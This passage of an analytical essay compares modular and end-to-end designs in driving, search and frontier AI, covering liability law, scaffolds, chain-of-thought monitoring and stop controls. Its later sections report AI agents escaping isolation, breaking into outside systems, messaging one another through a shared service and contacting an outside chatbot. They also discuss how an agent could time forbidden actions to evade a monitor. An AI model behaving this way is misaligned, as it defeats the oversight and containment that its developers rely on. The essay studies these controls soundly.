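### Benavides v. Tesla

Liability law applies after someone has been hurt, so it can influence design without prescribing a particular design. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

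The jury put total compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making its share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The crash happened in April 2019, about five years before Tesla's end-to-end version 12, so the case did not involve an end-to-end system. The Autopilot of 2019 used neural networks to interpret camera images and a good deal of hand-written code to decide what to do. The plaintiffs argued mainly that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and gave them an inflated idea of what it could do. They could have made the same arguments about an end-to-end system sold in the same way.

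Readable outputs seem to have hurt Tesla in this case. The plaintiffs' experts recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it couldn't find, and the data reportedly showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle. A jury can easily understand that a car detected an obstacle and drove into it. The plaintiffs couldn't have made that point if the car had used a network with no readable detections.

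### When complexity shifts the burden of proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes opacity less useful as a defence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But if they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

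Another presumption applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, a causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. If the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

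Suppose a manufacturer faces claims over 100 crashes. Its car caused 20 of them and appears to have caused another 30, but something else was to blame for those 30. If victims had to prove exactly what went wrong inside an opaque network, the manufacturer might escape liability even for the 20. Under the presumption, it could lose all 50 cases unless it could show what happened. With a readable log that settled every case, it would lose only the 20 in which its car was at fault.

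Opacity therefore tends to help a manufacturer where the victim carries the whole burden of proof, and to hurt it where a court can presume a step the victim can't prove. The harm is greatest for a company whose cars are usually not at fault, because it has the most to gain from a clear record. Modules are one way to get such a record, but a manufacturer could also rebut a claim with the camera recording and proof that no car could have stopped in time, without explaining the network's reasoning.

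The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the company that built it into the product. If a carmaker buys its driving model from one company and its brakes from another, all three will want to know whose part failed. They therefore have a reason to record what passes between their products, as one would expect from the economic arguments for modules.

### Does the law explain the designs?

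If approval rules were the main reason that engineers keep modules, modular systems should be commonest where a regulator has to approve the product.

| Product | Approval before use | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Google's web ranking | None | Separate stages with hand-tuned signals |
| Google's text translation | None | One network |
| Waymo's robotaxis | No federal approval; permits in some states | Jointly trained parts and a separate check |
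| Tesla's robotaxis | The same | Closer to one network |
| End-to-end driver assistance in the EU | Required, with an exemption | End to end |
| Critical aircraft software | Required | Hand-written code traced to requirements |

The pattern is weak, because modules can survive without an approval regime. Google kept a ranking formula that its engineers can inspect, although no regulator has to approve it. Since 2020 an EU regulation has required search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings, but they can do that without a hand-tuned formula, and Google has preferred one since at least 2008.

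Waymo and Tesla make a closer comparison because they chose different designs under the same federal law. The law allowed both designs, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The Dutch procedure suggests that if the United States had required approval, Tesla would have faced more tests and a longer wait before using end-to-end driving on American roads, but not necessarily a ban.

Law could still matter in ways the table doesn't show. Waymo may keep its separate check partly because it expects stricter rules or large damages after a serious crash, and that motive might not appear in any public document. In aviation, the industry's earlier experience with aircraft failures may have led to both the strict standard and the hand-written code. Comparing six products can't separate these influences, because their fields also differ in danger, data and cost.

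A company that sold the same driving model under two legal systems would provide better evidence. If Tesla or Wayve added a limiter, readable detections or an independent checker to its European cars but not its American ones, the rules would be the obvious explanation. If only the paperwork differed, the law would have changed how the company proves that its system is safe, but not how it builds the system.

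## What each view predicts for frontier AI systems

A frontier AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or coding agent, built on one of the most capable general-purpose models. The model is a single jointly trained network with no human-designed interfaces between its parts, but the software around it is modular. The three explanations for what happened in speech, translation, search and driving lead to different predictions about which of that software's jobs will move into the network.

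### One network inside, modules outside

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that the shop charged her twice. A typical system might handle the message like this:

1. A safety classifier, which sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, checks the message.
2. A model router chooses which network will answer, sending easy requests to a cheap one and hard requests to an expensive one.
3. The network writes out some reasoning and proposes an action: refund £40 on order 1182.
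4. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software that gives the network tools, memory and a sequence of steps, confirms that the agent may refund up to £100 and calls the payment system.
5. A monitor, often another language model, reads the record and can raise an alarm. A stop control lets staff halt the agent.

Engineers can test or replace any of these parts separately, but they can replace the network only as a whole. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness, also called a scaffold, is all the code and configuration outside the model.

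Many frontier networks use a design called "mixture of experts", which isn't modular despite its name. Some layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a learned gate sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the network stays idle at any moment. But nobody assigns the experts defined jobs, and they are trained together with the gate and the rest of the network. If an engineer replaced one expert with its counterpart from another training run, the replacement would receive vectors in a form it wasn't trained to process. A layer with 64 experts that uses four at a time has about 635,000 possible combinations, and the gate selects a combination for every token. Engineers can't use those selections to trace a legal error to an expert responsible for law.

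### Drexler's services and Berkeley's compound systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected highly capable AI to be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and argued that it needn't be a single agent pursuing its own goals. He thought the services could together do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose plans, another might check the loads and a third might estimate the cost, with people choosing among the results. Each service would have limited resources, and people could use some services to check others.

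Companies have since departed from Drexler's model by training one network to translate, write programs and answer legal questions, then selling it with different instructions and tools for each use. His bounds therefore exist mostly in this scaffold of instructions and tools around the network. This probably weakens the checking he hoped for, because a service that proposes and a service that checks may make the same mistakes if both run on the same network.

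*The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, a February 2024 essay by researchers at Berkeley, makes a more practical case for multiple parts. A compound system combines components such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool and a program that tests answers. In the essay's hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming contest problems. Tripling the training budget might raise this to 35%, while a system that generates many solutions and tests each one might reach 80%.

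The arithmetic is plausible. If attempts were independent and the test were perfect, five attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would solve the problem 83% of the time. In practice, a model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again, so it needs more attempts. The essay also argued that a compound system is easier to control and can use information newer than the model's training data.

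Coding agents now do much of this themselves. The model writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, choosing each step itself instead of following an order set by a scaffold. The model still uses an external program to run the tests.

### Will models absorb their scaffolds?

If end-to-end learning outperforms modular design given enough scale, better models should replace scaffolds and, eventually, written intermediate steps. A scaffold that makes a model plan, search, and then check its answer is based on an engineer's theory of how to do the task, and Sutton warned against building that kind of knowledge into AI systems.

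*ReCreate* (2026) argues that human-designed scaffolds limit performance. It compared five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. Only 52 of the faults were solved by all five, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one of the others solved. Some of that variation may be chance, since the same scaffold can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *ReCreate* also recommends having a program improve the scaffold, which is different from removing it.

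A direct test of the forecast is to run one model in simple and elaborate scaffolds, then repeat this with a better model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects such results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compares a minimal scaffold with an optimised one on the USPTO benchmark.

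| Test | Model | Gap between scaffolds | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 points (33.6% to 53.6%) | Runs from the worst scaffold to the best |
| Software faults | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 points (76.8% to 77.6%) | Compares only a minimal and a rich scaffold |
| Software faults | Versions of GPT-5 | 7.2 points (72.8% to 80.0%) | Versions and settings differ |
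| USPTO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 points (33.0% to 58.0%) | One specialised benchmark |
| GAIA, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 or 28 points | Tools differ and reasoning was off |
| GAIA, harder questions | GPT-5.5 | 6 points | The same |

The results on software faults support the forecast. The minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has only about 100 lines of code, but with Opus 4.5 it came within four faults of a far more complex one. Changing the model inside mini-SWE-agent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 raised its score by 24 points. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise found that complex scaffolds beat mini-SWE-agent on this benchmark by about 10 to 14 points with weaker models, and that their advantage generally shrank as the models improved.

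The gaps between scaffolds shrink partly because a model that already fixes three quarters of the faults has less room to improve. But a better scaffold also eliminates a smaller share of the remaining failures. The best scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet eliminated 30% of the failures that occurred with the worst one, while the richer scaffold for Opus 4.5 eliminated about 3%.

Before the test, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found the opposite within Anthropic's models. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from the two structured scaffolds. One separates planning from execution, and the other also adds a role that rates progress. The gap was 14 points across all runs, and 28 after excluding runs that failed because of a software bug. GPT-5.5 hardly gained at all, so a model's maker may matter more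 than its strength.

The experiment has two weaknesses that matter for the forecast. The simple scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for some of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so a separate planning stage may have supplied reasoning that the models would normally have produced themselves. If so, the result is weak evidence about scaffolds around models that are free to reason.

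A scaffold can also make a weak model perform worse. In *Harness-Zero*, a second copy of the model reviewed each step before the first copy took the next one. With the weakest model tested, the reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it examined and made the results worse. *Beyond the Model* suggests that very weak models can't use a complex scaffold and strong models often don't need one.

However, whether a model counts as strong depends on the task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a ten-model comparison by Hu and colleagues in which the gains from scaffolding shrank for repairing faults but grew for open-ended work on whole code repositories. These two patterns from one study suggest, but can't prove, that models outgrow the scaffold for one task and engineers then build a new one for a harder task.

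### Which parts disappear

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, will become unnecessary. Parts that separate roles or manage what each agent has to read may last. It also notes that some scaffold is necessary whenever a task involves more text than a model can take in at once. If that limit is a million tokens and each step of a project adds 20,000, the model runs out of room after 50 steps, and the scaffold has to choose what to keep.

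An experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited in *Harness Engineering* (2026), fits this prediction. Adding long-term memory raised a coding agent's score by 5.6 points, adding tools raised it by 3.3, and adding middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) raised it by 2.2. Changing only the general instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points. The resulting scaffold also worked with four model families.

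Routers will probably last as long as they save money. If an expensive network costs ten times as much as a cheap one and 80% of requests are easy, sending the easy ones to the cheap network cuts the average cost per request by 72%. Search engines put fast filters before slow networks for the same reason. A single network could replace the router by learning to do less work on easy requests.

A model's ability to absorb its scaffold may also have a theoretical limit. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to perform every step of a scaffold may be unable to represent the whole computation. In a maze search, for example, the model only has to suggest a turn at each junction, while the scaffold records dead ends and backtracks. A model that has to produce the whole route by itself must also do that work, so it may need to be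 larger or take more reasoning steps.

The two parts of the scale forecast can therefore conflict. A model may take over a scaffold's function by writing a longer chain of reasoning, which replaces one kind of intermediate step with another.

It would be evidence against the forecast if elaborate scaffolds kept the same advantage over simple ones on the same unsolved tasks through several generations of models. A fair test would give both kinds of scaffold the same tools and computing budget and leave the models' reasoning on. If simple scaffolds caught up only on benchmarks that models had nearly solved, that would be weak support for the forecast.

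### Steps that aid learning

The task-splitting view predicts that intermediate steps will persist where they make a task easier to learn, as they did in the parity experiments. But a network may need these steps only during training, since Huang and colleagues showed that it can learn to work without them afterward.

The forecast is therefore more about how companies train models than about what customers see. It is that developers will keep using worked solutions, easier versions of hard problems, or scores for partial progress. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that a scaffold's successful attempts can also become training data for the model. A model trained on those attempts keeps the engineer's way of dividing a task after the scaffold is removed.

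Current reasoning models complicate this forecast. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct final answer without labelling any steps. Their success may support end-to-end training less than it appears to, because the models write their own intermediate steps and could have learned how from the human explanations, proofs and corrected programs in their pretraining text.

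A developer could test this by training two models of the same size with the same computing budget, one with worked solutions and one with only questions and answers. Under the task-splitting view, the second model should fall further behind as the number of dependent steps in a problem grows. If it did as well as the first on problems with 5, 50 and 500 steps, this forecast would be wrong. Removing every worked solution from the pretraining text would be difficult, so a small experiment on an artificial subject is more realistic than one on a frontier model.

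### Written reasoning as an interface

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the closest thing to a readable interface inside a frontier system. The model continues from the text it writes, and a monitor can read the same text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, said that such monitoring offers a chance to catch a model's intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile.

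A model's written reasoning has the same weakness as a transcript in a jointly trained speech translator. It doesn't show everything the model uses, because learned vectors from earlier in the reasoning also affect what comes next. Training usually rewards the final answer, and it doesn't require the text to be a complete account of how the model got there.

Written steps still help a model calculate. Each time a network produces a piece of a word, the calculation passes through a fixed number of layers. A problem that needs a thousand calculations, each depending on the one before, may not fit into a single pass through a hundred layers. Writing intermediate results lets the model use many passes. An engineer could instead feed vectors from one pass into the next, which would keep the intermediate steps but leave them in a form nobody could read.

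OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint or cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Across two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability didn't fall much, though OpenAI cautioned that larger runs might reduce it.

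A larger network does more computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning for longer could match a large model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. It called the extra computation, or the slight loss of ability, a "monitorability tax".

Later evidence gives more reason to doubt that the interface will last. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its Astra model revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

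The scale view would predict that written steps become less useful for oversight even if they don't disappear, because a model can write a long and useful explanation that leaves out the part a monitor needs. The accountability view predicts that somebody will object, since a company that can't reconstruct why its agent deleted a database will have trouble answering to the customer. If developers start accepting the monitorability tax in products that act for people, that would suggest accountability can preserve a readable interface even at some loss of ability. So far the public evidence shows only that OpenAI has measured the tax.

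### Checks where systems act

The accountability view predicts separate checks at the points where a system acts, such as when it sends money, changes a file or publishes a message. A proposed action makes a good interface because its meaning is exact. A simple program can check "Refund £40 on order 1182", but there is no agreed way to measure how well the network understood the complaint behind the refund. Waymo likewise checks the path that its main model proposes.

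OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a large set of such controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists four layers:

- Alignment trains the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach.
- Blocking safeguards include classifiers that stop dangerous requests or actions.
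- Monitoring looks for strange behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene.

Only alignment works inside the network. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* similarly places data filtering and later training at the model level, and monitoring and access control at the service level.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves towards release. During research, the company depends mostly on isolation and monitoring because it considers alignment too unreliable to prevent harm alone. When staff start using the model for real work, isolation offers less protection because the model can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools, and generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on a reviewer that sends risky operations back to a person.

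The stop control is the most conventional module. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system fails. Because the system acts on the computers that run the model, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment.

Agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and if each issued a command every five seconds, they would issue 70,000 commands before stopping. The limit also covers only the final step. In September 2026, a research agent used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours.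 Deciding what to do took far longer than stopping the job with a working switch would have.

Separate pieces of software can still fail together if they share a component. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' environments were supposed to be separate, but they were all connected to a shared service for software packages, which the agents used to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

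An agent might also choose the cases in which the check fails, which heavy snow can't do to a camera and a radar. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1% of such attempts. If the two are independent, one task in a million ends in an unnoticed violation. If the agent makes the attempt mainly when it expects to escape notice, the monitor might miss half, and the rate would be one in 20,000, or fifty times higher. These figures are invented, but they show why a monitor's average score on a test may be a poor predictor of how it performs against a capable agent.

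These controls don't clearly favour the accountability view over the task-splitting view, which also predicts independent checks for rare and serious failures. Ordinary transactions are a better test. A mistaken £40 refund isn't a disaster, so the task-splitting view gives little reason to check it independently. But a shop still has to settle disputes and correct its accounts, so the accountability view predicts a permission limit and a readable record. It would count against the accountability view if companies let agents spend money, delete files and sign contracts with no outside limits or records, and customers, insurers and courts accepted the model's own behaviour as enough.

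OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which could be another reason to keep controls that engineers can test separately.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A driving system has intermediate variables that most engineers can agree on. If it reports that a cyclist is five metres behind and moving at 20 kilometres an hour, someone can check both numbers. Frontier models have no comparable set of variables. The variables useful for answering a question about a lease have little in common with those for repairing a program, and no instrument measures some of the most important ones, such as whether a user means harm. Written reasoning can cover every subject because it has no fixed list of contents, but this also makes it hard to test for omissions.

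Frontier models are also used for many different tasks. By the 3/N rule, to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 for each of a thousand uses, a developer would need 30 million cases without a failure, and users would soon find new uses that those cases didn't cover. A good overall score could hide a serious fault in one use.

Waymo can limit its cars to streets it has studied. A general model has no fixed operating area, but a customer can give it one. A shop, for example, can use an agent that sees only the shop's orders, refunds up to £100 and contacts only the shop's customers. These limits make the product much easier to test without changing the network. Drexler's proposal seems most likely to survive in this form, with one general network inside many bounded products. This is an inference from how companies sell models now, and it would look wrong if customers came to prefer one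 agent with broad access over several restricted ones.

Web search may be a better comparison than driving in one respect, because people constantly try to trick search engines and AI models, while other drivers rarely try to trick a robotaxi. Google's engineers wanted a formula that let them find and block new tricks quickly. An AI company can similarly update a classifier in front of the model without waiting to retrain the network. This supports making quick repairs outside the network, though it doesn't show that the classifier will catch the next trick.

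None of the four fields has a close precedent for how developers sell frontier models as modules. A customer's software sends text to a model and receives text back, so the customer can change suppliers with little new code. Baldwin and Clark would value that option. But the behaviour behind a text interface can change while the interface stays the same. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a survey of 66 combinations of models and scaffolds in which changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of the models.

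*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also found that the scaffold changes how a model works. In its test, agents try to reproduce published research. Opus 4.5 used its vision to read material at a rate of 3% in one scaffold and 62% in another. So a company that buys the model with the highest score may not get the best product, and one that replaces its model should probably test the whole system again, even if all the interfaces still match.
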